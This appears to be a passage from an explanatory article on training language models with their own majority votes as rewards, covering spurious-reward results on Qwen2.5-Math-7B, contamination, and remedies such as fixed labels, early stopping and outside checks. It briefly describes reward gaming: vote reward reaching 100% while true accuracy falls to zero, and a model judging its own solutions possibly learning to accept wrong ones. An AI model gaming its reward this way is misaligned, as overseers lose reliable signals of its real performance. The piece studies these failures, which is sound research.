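A model's improvement after training on its own majority votes doesn't show that most of those votes were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with much worse rewards than majority votes, for 300 steps on math problems separate from MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

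| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third row, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched that wrong answer. Training on these labels, all of them wrong, produced almost nine tenths of the gain from ordinary votes. For this model, a gain of more than 20 points is therefore almost no evidence of how many pseudo-labels were right.

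Training may improve accuracy partly by bringing out a habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. On MATH-500, 60.9% of its responses with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards. But this increase can't explain the whole improvement. If the two accuracies stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points. Using code every time would add about 11.5, just over half of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards.

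In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on how far an update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can favor behavior that was already likely, even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

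The model may also have seen the test problems before the experiment, which is called contamination. Qwen2.5 models were trained on text from the web, which includes code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes many reinforcement learning results on these models unreliable. If the model had seen the problems, training could improve its recall of stored answers without making it better at mathematics.

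Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, wrong labels and random rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while true labels raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, AIME 2025 may also be harder for this model, so the comparison doesn't prove contamination.

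*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for layers that switch from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterward. But a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that rule, so the paper assumes the leakage it is meant to show.

Gains outside the Qwen family are more informative. Shao and colleagues found that wrong and random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, so improvements in those models are less likely to come from such side effects. In their tests, TTRL often failed to help those models too. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues stopped training after 100 steps, which may explain some of the disagreement.

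A fair test of vote training would also train the same model on random or deliberately wrong labels, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to the votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that difference is 3 to 6 points of the 27-point gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also propose comparing the trained model with the original model prompted with worked examples, which takes less compute. If training improved the model's reasoning, the trained model should at least score higher.

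### What each remedy changes

The main remedies act on different parts of the process.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires | What happens to a wrong majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed before training | The label stops following the model | One round of voting | Training still rewards it |
| Early stopping | The length of training | A small labeled set | Its share grows for less time |
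| Outside checks | The source of the reward | A way to check answers | The check may reject it |

With fixed labels, a model can no longer earn full reward by answering 1 to every question, because that matches only the questions whose stored label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues computed majority answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on them throughout. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, and accuracy was similar. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the update that true labels would give. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but slow learning.

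Holding the labels fixed isn't enough to protect accuracy if the samples are old too. In one test, He and colleagues had a model answer 1,024 questions eight times each, then updated it 1,024 times on those same responses and rewards. Vote reward reached 100%, while accuracy on three benchmarks fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, drew new samples during training.

Keeping the labels fixed also doesn't preserve frequency as a predictor of correctness, because training still pushes the frequency of each stored answer toward 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Anyone who wants to use agreement later should save the original model's answer counts, which training can't change.

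Early stopping needs only a few known answers. Shafayat et al. held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. Vote reward and KL divergence from the original model, which can be measured without labels, also gave warning: both jumped when accuracy began to fall. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from true labels. They say this needs no correct answers, but they define that step as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and finding it by that definition requires knowing the correct answers.

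Of these remedies, only outside checks, such as the tool-verified voting described earlier, can tell a popular wrong answer from a right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* argues that the votes alone are generally not enough to do this.

He and colleagues tried a weaker check on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged it under a separate prompt, and that judgment set the reward. The proportion of correct rewards dipped at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts. Because the model judged its own solutions, it could still have learned to write ones that it wrongly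 accepts. A short program that evaluates the arithmetic would remove that risk, but few of the questions for which people rely on voting are so easy to check.
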